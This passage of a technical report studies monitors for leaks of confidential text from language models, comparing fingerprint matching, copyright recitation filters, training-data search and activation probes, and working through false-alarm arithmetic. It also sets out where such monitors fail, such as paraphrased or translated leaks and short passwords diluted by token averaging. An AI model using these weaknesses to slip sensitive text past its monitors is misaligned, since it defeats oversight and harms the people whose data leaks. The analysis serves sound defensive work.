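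The test was easy because Enron's employees could not have written anything that overlapped much with records invented years later, whereas a company's ordinary mail often shares forms and standard paragraphs with its confidential files. Shu and Yao also tested leaks in which programs altered a Wikipedia article while sending it out. A blogging program replaced each space with a plus sign, and a keystroke logger added labels and typing errors. The scores varied with the amount of alteration. Few runs of eight characters in English prose lack a space, so replacing the spaces changes most of the fingerprints. Shu and Yao note that shorter runs would help but might cause more false alarms.

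Shu and Yao mainly wanted to let an outside company do the scanning without learning the secrets. Ordinary fingerprints hide the text only until there is a match, when the scanning company can read the matching passage in the packet. Their longer report explains that the owner can prevent this by randomizing the last few bits of each fingerprint before handing it over. The scanning company then reports every close match, and the owner, who has the true fingerprints, discards the false ones. If the owner randomizes ten bits, roughly a thousand possible fingerprints match each secret one, so the scanning company can't tell which matches are real. The accuracy tests did not include this step, but it should not increase the number of alarms the owner acts on.

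Breitinger and Baggili's study used more realistic documents: 4,457 files from US government websites, including web pages, PDFs, images and Microsoft Office files. They divided the files into packets of 1,460 bytes to simulate network traffic. Their program hashes the protected files in chunks of about 64 bytes and stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a chunk, the program uses several hash functions to choose bits and sets them to 1. A chunk checked later passes if all the bits chosen for it are 1. Stored chunks always pass, but another chunk can also pass if the stored ones happen to have set all of its bits. With ten hash functions and half the bits set, the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. The program flags a packet only if at least eight chunks in a row pass, which makes an accidental alarm very unlikely.

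They report false-positive rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, but these are rates per packet, and a file may contain hundreds of packets. Their counts also give the rate per file:

| Test | False alarms per packet | False alarms per file |
|---|---|---|
| Each type of file compared with all other types | 45 of 1,311,576 (0.003%) | 25 of 4,457 (0.6%) |
| 100 protected files, with the rest as traffic | 152 of 1,284,738 (0.012%) | 59 of 4,357 (1.4%) |

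The first row counts matches that a second program did not confirm, and the second row counts every match with a PDF as false. Both probably overstate the error rate, since some of those files did share content. Even so, a company that scans whole attachments should expect an error rate closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000. A chatbot monitor should make fewer false matches, because a 500-word reply fills only two or three packets and contains none of the hidden file structure that caused many of these errors. The rates per packet are below Carlini and colleagues' benchmark of 0.1 percent, whereas Chauhan and Revankar's activation detector flagged 1.5 percent of harmless prompts.

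Matching can only find text that someone has already identified as confidential. Companies have also trained classifiers to identify it, with much higher error rates. Park (2010), in *A Text Mining Approach to Confidential Document Detection for Data Loss Prevention*, collected 957 documents at IBM that contained a phrase such as "IBM Confidential" or "do not distribute". People who read them judged 565 to be confidential and 392 not, since a phrase like that also appears in, for example, instructions on when to use it. Park's classifier considered where the label appeared, whether it was in capitals, the grammar of the words around it and the age of the file:

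| Method | Precision | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label near the start of the document | 57% | 100% |
| Commercial classifier based on topic | 82% | 81% |
| Park's classifier | 91% | 86% |

The figures in the first row can't be quite right, because flagging all 957 documents would give a precision of 59 percent. Even so, the label search was evidently of no use. Park's classifier did much better, though its figures imply about 50 false alarms among the 392 harmless documents, a false-positive rate of around 13 percent. Its precision would be much lower in ordinary mail, where far fewer documents are confidential than in this test, in which more than half were.

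### Templates and boilerplate

Most false alarms from fingerprinting are real matches with harmless text. If a confidential contract quotes a statute, the contract's fingerprints include the statute's, so anyone who quotes the same statute will set off an alarm. On 20,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found that the most common runs of characters came from menus, legal disclaimers and repetitive strings. Breitinger and Baggili's false matches included web pages with the same layout but different contents, and the hidden structure of PDF files.

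The best remedy is to remove the harmless text from the index. MOSS does this with code that a teacher gives to the whole class. The teacher submits that code separately, and MOSS discards any match with it. Breitinger and Baggili automatically filter out chunks with little variety, such as long runs of zeros. In their first test, the filter reduced the number of flagged packets from 10,288 to 4,510 and raised the share that the second program confirmed from 67 to 99 percent. But when the protected files themselves were sent, the share of packets the system recognized fell from 92 to 76 percent, though it still recognized at least one packet from 98.7 percent of the files. Breitinger and Baggili also suggest collecting files that have nothing important in common and ignoring any chunk that appears in many of them.

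Microsoft's data-loss prevention product, Purview, lets a company upload a blank form, such as a patent application, and then looks for outgoing documents that contain the form's wording. The wording itself is harmless, but a document that contains it is probably a completed application. The company doesn't have to register each new application, but an empty copy of the form matches just as well as a completed one.

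The company sets how much of the text has to match, from 30 to 90 percent, and can set separate levels for low, medium and high confidence. Microsoft's *Apply document fingerprinting for templates* gives 50, 70 and 90 percent as an example. Microsoft advises companies to fingerprint only a few valuable documents, review the matches regularly, and raise the threshold if there are too many false positives or lower it if there are too many misses. It gives no error rates for the levels.

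An exact setting is also available, which detects a file only if its text is identical to the original. Microsoft recommends it for critical documents with a rigid structure and otherwise prefers a high percentage, because saving a file as a PDF or adding a header can break an exact match. Fingerprinting doesn't work on password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files larger than 4 megabytes. A company can create only about 100 fingerprints.

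Some alarms flag sensitive text that the sender has a legitimate reason to share. For example, a legal department has to send patent applications to outside lawyers. Microsoft lets companies exempt such departments or allow employees to override a warning if they give a business reason. These exceptions account for who is sending the information and to whom, which, according to the theory of contextual integrity, the text alone can't show.

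### Filters for code and copyrighted text

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, has one of the longest-running text-matching filters on a language model's output. In an early study, GitHub (2021) compared Copilot's suggestions with the model's training code. An automatic search found nothing significant for most suggestions but flagged 473 cases, which a researcher sorted by hand. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, introduced in June 2022, to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces.

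Copilot now compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. Customers can block matching suggestions or allow them with a reference to the source, though GitHub says some Copilot products don't support blocking. According to GitHub, less than 1 percent of suggestions typically match. Many of those matches may be code that anyone would write or that its author lets everyone use, so the figure is not an error rate.

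References make such cases easy to check. GitHub's sample log entry concerns "fizzbuzz", a beginner's exercise that thousands of people have solved in much the same way. The entry gives the web address of a matching file, though the license information is missing. A programmer can open the file, recognize the exercise and dismiss the match.

The index behind Copilot's filter leaves out private repositories and anything stored outside GitHub, so the filter wouldn't detect the model reproducing a company's confidential code. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so the filter may also miss recent public code. For suggestions that appear as the programmer types, Copilot provides references only if the programmer accepts them unchanged.

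Google's filter covers ordinary text as well as code. Its Gemini models can stop mid-reply and return the reason "RECITATION", which Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* defines as a potential copyright violation. The API lists a separate reason for sensitive personal information. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says the output "may resemble certain data" and suggests a more distinctive prompt or more randomness in choosing tokens. Neither document explains how Google detects the resemblance. Some developers say their stopped replies came with a link to a source, which suggests Google compares the output with stored text.

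Developers have complained on Google's forums that replies were cut off when a model processed documents that they or their customers supplied. In *finishReason*, Daniel describes a legal assistant that analyzes users' own contracts, leases and court reports. In one case, a user supplied about 255,000 tokens of text, and the reply stopped after 347 tokens with a message about existing copyrighted works. *Encountering the finishReason* reports the same problem with a program that extracts text from documents its developers have permission to use. *RECITATION just started out the blue* describes an older Gemini model that stopped while processing public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and cited a patent application as the source.

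These anecdotes don't show how often the filter makes mistakes, because people who have no trouble rarely post about it. But we would expect such reports when private files contain public text. For example, a lease based on a published form matches that form, even if the tenant has every right to a summary of the lease.

In these cases the text was already in the request, so a filter could ignore matches with the user's own documents, as MOSS ignores matches with a teacher's code. It would still have to flag matches with the system prompt and other customers' records, since the user may have no right to see those.

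### Searching the training data

A developer can also search everything its model was trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Starting from each token in a reply, it finds the longest run of text that also appears in the training data.

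The search is fast because the system indexes the training data in advance. The index lists every stretch of text that starts at some token and runs to the end of the data, sorted like the entries in a dictionary. To check a reply from a given token onward, the system finds where that text would fit in the list. One of the two neighboring entries will share the longest opening with it, so one search per token is enough. For replies with an average length of 458 tokens, the process took 4.46 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage.

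Even an original reply contains many short phrases that appear somewhere in trillions of tokens. To find the more distinctive ones, the system multiplies together how common each token in the run is:

score = *f*(*t*₁) × *f*(*t*₂) × … × *f*(*tₙ*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the share of all training tokens that are *t*. A run of ten tokens that each make up 1 percent of the data scores 10⁻²⁰, while a run of four tokens that each make up a millionth of it scores 10⁻²⁴. The shorter run counts as more distinctive because its score is lower. This is sensible for detecting leaks, because a name and an account number may be only a few tokens long. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest runs, but that retrieved less relevant documents.

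OLMoTrace would not work as an alarm in its present form because it has no fixed threshold for how distinctive a match must be. It keeps up to one matching run for every 20 tokens of the reply, or up to about 23 in a reply of 458 tokens. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, in words that also appear in its training data. Nobody would call this a leak, because many people have written the same sentence. An operator would need to add a fixed threshold, which it could set from the scores of harmless replies using the conformal method that Cooper and colleagues apply to extraction.

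Liu and colleagues caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model to write the text. This limitation matters more to researchers explaining the model's behavior than to the operator of a leak monitor. They also point out that the tool could expose personal or copyrighted material in the training data. A leak monitor should therefore show the source document to a reviewer and not to the user.

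Exact search fails when a model alters what it copies. If the model renames a variable in a block of code, each matching run ends at the new name. Winnowing works better because the unchanged code between the names keeps its fingerprints, but comparing a snippet with billions of files takes too long. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) combines winnowing with a faster search. A neural network converts each file or snippet into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that a snippet and its source file get similar lists. The system finds the 100 files whose lists are closest to the snippet's, then ranks them by how many fingerprints they share with the snippet.

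The system was tested on fragments from a collection of 100,000 code files, with some of the repeated words in each fragment replaced by random strings. For fragments of 30 tokens, it ranked the true source about as high as winnowing alone did. For fragments of 60 tokens or more, it did up to 5.4 percent better. Because every fragment had a source in the collection, the test measured how well the system ranks candidates but not how often it would flag original code.

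Matching can also prevent a copy instead of detecting it afterward. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* describes a system that checks each token before the model adds it to the text. If the token would complete a run of, say, ten tokens that appears in the training data, the system sets its probability to zero and the model chooses another. The system stores the training data in a Bloom filter, so the check is quick. A false alarm usually does little harm, since it only makes the model choose a different word.

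The filter for an 800-gigabyte collection took up 1.6 gigabytes. To save space, the researchers stored only runs that appear more than once, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. A private record that appears only once would not be in the filter. Storing every run would take 40.5 gigabytes, which is still manageable for a large developer.

The filter blocked every verbatim copy of the text it covered, but the models still produced close paraphrases of memorized passages. Any filter that looks for exact copies has this limitation, which matters because a near-copy of a medical record reveals as much as an exact one. A separate test without the filter found up to twice as many memorized passages when it counted near-copies as well as exact ones.

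### Alarms with and without a source

A text match can identify the source, which is its most useful feature. A reviewer can compare the reply with the original, see which words they share, and decide whether the alarm is justified. GitHub's log entries allow this comparison. A probe provides only a score, and a reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.97 whether a passage came from a customer's file or is just unusually predictable. The operator also can't easily correct a probe's false alarm, but can stop false matches with a disclaimer by adding it to the list of harmless text.

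Some matching systems, such as Bloom filters, can show that a passage resembles something in the protected collection but not which document it came from. This information is enough to block a word, but an operator who wants to investigate alarms should store each fingerprint with the name and position of its source, as MOSS does.

Monitoring activations would avoid storing a copy of the protected text, but fingerprinting already comes close to that because the scanner needs only hashes, which are hard to turn back into long passages. Someone still has to register the text first. Shu and Yao point out that constantly revised documents need frequent new fingerprints, which may be impractical, and they leave this as an open problem. A company may also not know that a sensitive file exists until after it has leaked.

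This is less of a problem for text in the prompt, because the operator can fingerprint each system prompt and retrieved document as the request arrives. A developer can also index all of its training data without deciding in advance what is sensitive, but someone then has to decide which matches matter.

Activations are most likely to improve on text matching when the wording has changed. In Dong and colleagues' test with translated and encoded system prompts, a probe caught many leaks that a search for overlapping wording missed. An operator could use both, much as Gurioli and colleagues combine a neural network with winnowing. The probe would select suspicious replies, and a slower search would look for their source. A reviewer could check the alarm against any document the search found, but would have only the probe's score if the model had paraphrased the document or nobody had registered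 it.

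## How accurate a leak monitor would have to be

Nearly every response that a leak monitor checks will be harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes this problem for programs that detect network break-ins. The same arithmetic gives the accuracy a leak monitor would need.

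### The arithmetic of rare events

A detector's precision depends on its two error rates and on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) / (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches 70 percent of intrusions and flags one harmless event in 100,000, about 58 percent of its alarms are real. Catching every intrusion would raise that share only to 66 percent. If the detector instead flagged one harmless event in 1,000, at most 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

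To apply this to a chatbot, take an illustrative service that writes ten million responses a day, of which one in 100,000 contains a leak. Suppose its monitor matches the 88 percent detection and 1.5 percent false positives of Chauhan and Revankar's activation detector:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Harmless responses | 149,999 | 9,849,901 | 9,999,900 |

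Only 88 of about 150,000 alarms are real leaks, a precision of 0.06 percent. Checking them all would take more than 300 people, each checking one alarm a minute for eight hours a day, and each person would find a real leak about twice a week. Catching all 100 leaks would raise the precision only to 0.07 percent.

Rearranging the formula gives the false-positive rate that a chosen precision requires:

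false-positive rate = (base rate × true-positive rate × (1 − precision)) / ((1 − base rate) × precision)

For half its alarms to be real, the monitor can flag only about 9 in every million harmless responses, roughly 1,700 times fewer than it does now. For nine in ten to be real, it can flag only about 1 in a million.

Requiring only half of a monitor's alarms to be correct is lenient. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggesting that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. No comparable experiments on intrusion detection existed at the time, but people who review leak alarms would probably react similarly.

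These targets apply to alarms that a person has to read. A monitor that makes the model write a new response, as Patel and Wang's filter does, can be useful even if it makes many more mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent, the service would rewrite about 150,000 harmless responses a day, which would add only about 1.5 percent to its computing costs. However, some of the new responses would be worse than the originals, and nobody would learn which alarms had been real.

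### How often models copy in ordinary use

The rate of one leak in 100,000 is a guess, since there seems to be no public count of sensitive leaks in live traffic. Researchers have instead measured how often models copy text of any kind.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando et al., 2024) tested popular chatbots on 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as tutorials, film reviews and travel posts. The researchers searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the output, ignoring text copied from the prompt. Depending on the model, 7 to 15 percent of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. About 2.5 percent of responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent a match of 1,000 characters.

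Overlap was about as common in roughly 73,000 real conversations with older models. It was three to ten times as common in explanatory writing as in creative writing, so the base rate depends on what a service's customers ask for. The web text ended in March 2022, so these figures exclude copies of newer text.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided that problem by testing three open models whose entire training data is public. They prompted the models with ordinary sentences that do not appear in that data. At most 0.03 percent of the outputs were passages of 50 or more tokens that appeared in full in a training document. The figure was 0.14 to 0.52 percent when the prompts were the openings of training documents.

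These were base models, which may behave differently from chatbots. The measure also misses any output that copies a long passage and then adds a few new words. With no prompt, the models usually copied at least as much as when prompted with the openings of training documents, but most of the copied text was licenses, code and templates.

The next table applies the same 88 percent detection and 1.5 percent false positives to these events. For Copilot, it uses the upper limit of GitHub's estimate that less than 1 percent of suggestions match public code. The last two columns give the highest false-positive rate, per million harmless cases, that reaches each target:

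| Event to detect | Base rate | Precision | Half of alarms real | Nine in ten real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web match of 100 characters | 2.5% | 60% | 23,000 | 2,500 |
| Copilot suggestion that matches public code | 1% | 37% | 8,900 | 990 |
| Whole output of 50 tokens or more copied | 0.03% | 1.7% | 260 | 29 |
| Web match of 1,000 characters | 0.01% | 0.6% | 88 | 10 |
| Leak in the illustrative service | 0.001% | 0.06% | 9 | 1 |

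Most of the events in the top row, where current detectors look adequate, are not leaks. A perfect detector of 100-character matches would flag 250,000 of the service's responses every day. Even if these included all 100 leaks, only 0.04 percent of the alarms would be leaks, compared with 0.06 percent for the imperfect leak detector. Aerni and colleagues found that many shorter matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", and they call the line between common language and problematic regurgitation "fuzzy and subjective". Counting only matches of 1,000 characters would exclude most of the harmless cases, but it would also miss every password and most personal details.

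Better figures on how often leaks occur could come from the lawsuits newspapers have brought against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million user logs with identifying details removed. If one log in 100,000 contained a leak, the sample would include about 200 such logs, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15 percent.

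But the two sides disagree about the sample's value as evidence. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), The New York Times asks the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and accuses the company of failing to preserve logs. The Times also argues that the logs show, or would have shown if OpenAI had produced them properly, substantial and systematic regurgitation of the publishers' work. This is one side's argument rather than a measured rate, and it concerns news articles, not private data.

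### A small service with sensitive files

Suppose a law firm's assistant writes 2,000 responses a day about confidential cases, and one in 1,000 reveals something to the wrong person. With the same monitor, the firm gets about 32 alarms a day, of which one or two are real. The precision is only 5.5 percent, but one person could check all the alarms in about half an hour. The firm might worry more about the 12 percent of leaks that the monitor misses, which is about one every four days. It could reasonably lower the threshold to catch some of these leaks and accept more false alarms.

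The higher precision comes entirely from the higher base rate. If only one in 100,000 of the firm's responses contained a leak, the firm would have one leak every 50 days and about 1,500 false alarms between leaks. Axelsson warns that staff would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even if they had time to check them all.

Whether to check the alarms depends on the cost of a leak. If each check costs $5, the firm with one leak in 1,000 responses pays about $90 for each leak it catches, which is a low price for a law firm. The large service pays about $8,500, which may be worth it for a medical record but not for a paragraph of a news article.

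### From tokens to responses

Many of the probes described so far judge one token at a time, but an operator needs to know how many responses they would flag. If a probe wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, the share of harmless responses with at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of tokens in the response. A probe that is right about 99.9 percent of harmless tokens puts at least one false flag in 39 percent of 500-token responses. At 99 percent, the accuracy of Slonski's best single neuron, the figure is over 99 percent. To flag only 9 harmless responses in a million, the probe could make just one error in about 55 million tokens.

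A monitor could reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after several flagged tokens in a row. If errors were independent and accuracy were 99.9 percent per token, about 1 in 2,000 harmless responses would contain two false flags in a row, and about 1 in 2 million would contain three. Requiring three flags would then meet even the stricter target.

But errors are unlikely to be independent. If a probe wrongly flags one word of a harmless disclaimer as memorized text, it will probably flag the next word too. Suppose the probe still flags 0.1 percent of harmless tokens overall, but each false flag has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. Three false flags in a row would then occur in about 6 percent of harmless responses. To reduce that to 9 in a million, the monitor would have to require 16 flagged tokens in a row, and many passwords are shorter than that.

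Averaging the scores of neighboring tokens is a gentler version of the same idea. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses it in a system that detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains a probe on the average score over 16 tokens, so that one stray high score can't flag a whole conversation. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which requires storing only one number. This works well for weapons instructions, which usually take many sentences. But a leaked password of eight tokens would fill only half of a 16-token window, so even a strong signal would be diluted.

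### How much testing it takes

A low false-positive rate is hard to achieve and also hard to verify. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*, which gives a simple rule:

upper limit on the false-positive rate, with 95 percent confidence ≈ 3/*n*

A monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless responses could therefore still have a false-positive rate of almost 0.3 percent. In the illustrative service, that would mean nearly 30,000 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless responses with no false alarms, or about 475,000 with one. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million with none. The conformal test that Cooper and colleagues use for extraction has a similar limit, since it needs 99,999 controls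 to certify a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Chauhan and Revankar's 15 false alarms in 1,000 prompts are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.8 to 2.5 percent. That range rules out the target rate of 9 in a million, but showing that a detector meets the target would require a far larger test. Text matching has already passed a test of roughly the right size, on Shu and Yao's 517,424 emails, though that test was unusually easy.

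The cases also have to be independent and typical. Ten thousand responses based on the same 20 templates provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent ones. An operator could sample live traffic instead, but 300,000 responses would contain about three leaks at the illustrative base rate, so someone would have to examine every alarm to determine whether it was false.

Measuring the detection rate is harder still. Estimating a rate of 88 percent to within five percentage points takes about 160 leaks, and finding that many in live traffic would mean reading 16 million responses. Testers will almost certainly have to plant leaks, so the measured rate will depend on how closely the planted leaks resemble real ones.

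### Probes on live traffic

Google and Anthropic use activation probes to detect misuse of their models. Their results are the best available guide to how a leak monitor might perform at scale, although these probes detect requests for dangerous help rather than leaks.

Google's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues considered false alarms on ordinary traffic so costly that they gave them ten times the weight of missed attacks when choosing a threshold. They tested the probes on 33,132 short harmless prompts and on 812 long ones, which had an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. The probes differed mainly in how they combined the scores of individual tokens:

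| How the probe combines token scores | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.7% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 separate scorers | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.0% |

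Averaging the probe's scores over a whole prompt hides a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long prompt gives the probe many more chances to make a mistake. Kramár and colleagues selected the last design for further experiments because it largely avoids both problems. Its false-alarm rate of 1.23 percent on long prompts comes from only about ten false alarms, so the true rate could be twice as high. The design also flagged 6.7 percent of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity that resembled attacks. A leak monitor would similarly flag some harmless quotations and standard forms.

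These rates all come from test sets, but Anthropic measured its system on live traffic, in a trial alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A linear probe read the activations as the model wrote and sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight, and flagged 0.05 percent of queries. The false-positive rate was therefore at most 0.05 percent, since some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

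If a leak monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent and still caught 88 percent of leaks, the illustrative service would get about 5,000 false alarms a day instead of 150,000. Only 1.7 percent of the alarms would be real, and the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 50 for half of them to be real. Anthropic can accept a 0.05 percent false-positive rate because its system refuses the request and nobody has to review each case.

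The trial also shows that the system depended heavily on its second stage, which cleared about 99 percent of what the probe sent it. In offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a text classifier did. But the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. These results are good evidence that activations can add information to a monitor that reads the text. The tests cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show how the probe handles prompts as long as Google's.

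### A probe followed by a fingerprint check

A leak monitor could use the same two-stage design, in which a probe selects suspicious responses and a fingerprint check looks for their source. In the example service, the probe sends about 150,000 responses a day to the fingerprint check, including 88 of the 100 leaks.

Breitinger and Baggili measured a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent per packet. A response fills up to three packets, so this estimate assumes that the fingerprint check wrongly matches 0.03 percent of the harmless responses it examines. The combined system then raises about 45 false alarms. If every leak is an exact copy of registered text and the check finds all such copies, 88 of 133 alarms are real, a precision of 66 percent. The combined false-positive rate is 4.5 in a million, which meets the target of 9 in a million.

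But the check can't confirm a paraphrase or a leak of text that nobody has registered. Suppose that half the leaks are of these kinds:

| Design | Leaks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 88 | 150,000 | 0.06% |
| Fingerprint check alone | 50 | 3,000 | 1.6% |
| Probe, then fingerprint check | 44 | 45 | 49% |

The two-stage design gets close to the target but misses more than half of the leaks. The probe detected another 44, but they are among about 150,000 alarms with no matching source. The operator can either ignore those alarms and miss the leaks, or review them knowing that only about 0.03 percent are leaks. Because both stages must agree, the system also cannot catch any leak that the fingerprint check misses.

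The figure of 45 false alarms is also optimistic because it depends on the two stages making unrelated mistakes. Boilerplate tends to trigger both the probe and the fingerprint match. If responses flagged by the probe are ten times as likely as others to match by chance, there are 450 false alarms and precision falls to 9 percent. Removing boilerplate from the index would therefore help even more here than in a system that uses only fingerprints.

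A probe is most useful as a first stage if the second stage is slow. Searching OLMo 2's training data takes about 4.5 seconds per response, so checking all ten million responses a day would require more than 500 machines running around the clock, if each handled one response at a time. Checking only the 150,000 that the probe flags would require eight machines. This advantage may shrink, because Barmina and colleagues built a version of the search for large batches that was about 19 times as fast on copied text from OLMo 3's training data. Ordinary fingerprinting of a company's own documents is fast enough to run on every response, so the only reason to put a probe before it is to reduce false matches.

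A language model could replace the fingerprint check, as in Anthropic's system, and could detect some paraphrases. But in Dong and colleagues' test, a quarter of such a model's alarms were false, even though leaks were common. The model would also need the protected text, or a description of it, to identify leaks.

### Requirements beyond the error rate

An operator has to retrain and recalibrate a probe whenever the model changes. Training the same probe design on the same data can also give different results. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, and for one design the best test error was less than a third of the median. After every update, the operator would therefore need to repeat the test on 300,000 harmless responses with the exact probe it plans to use. A fingerprint index doesn't depend on the model and needs updating only when the protected documents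 change.

The monitor's accuracy also has to hold up when the inputs change and when users adapt to it.

If the model is an agent, the monitor has to check the arguments of its tool calls as well as its replies, which Chauhan and Revankar's detector does not do. Each call can raise a false alarm, so a rate of 9 in a million per call becomes about 270 in a million for a task with 30 calls, if errors are independent. Legitimate calls often contain real passwords, so the monitor also has to account for which passwords each tool may receive.

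Finally, the operator needs a rule for what counts as sensitive and who may see it, because without one nobody can tell which alarms are false. The rule has to be precise enough that different reviewers reach the same answer. If they disagree about one harmless response in 1,000, there will be more than 100 disagreements for every false alarm from a monitor that meets the target.
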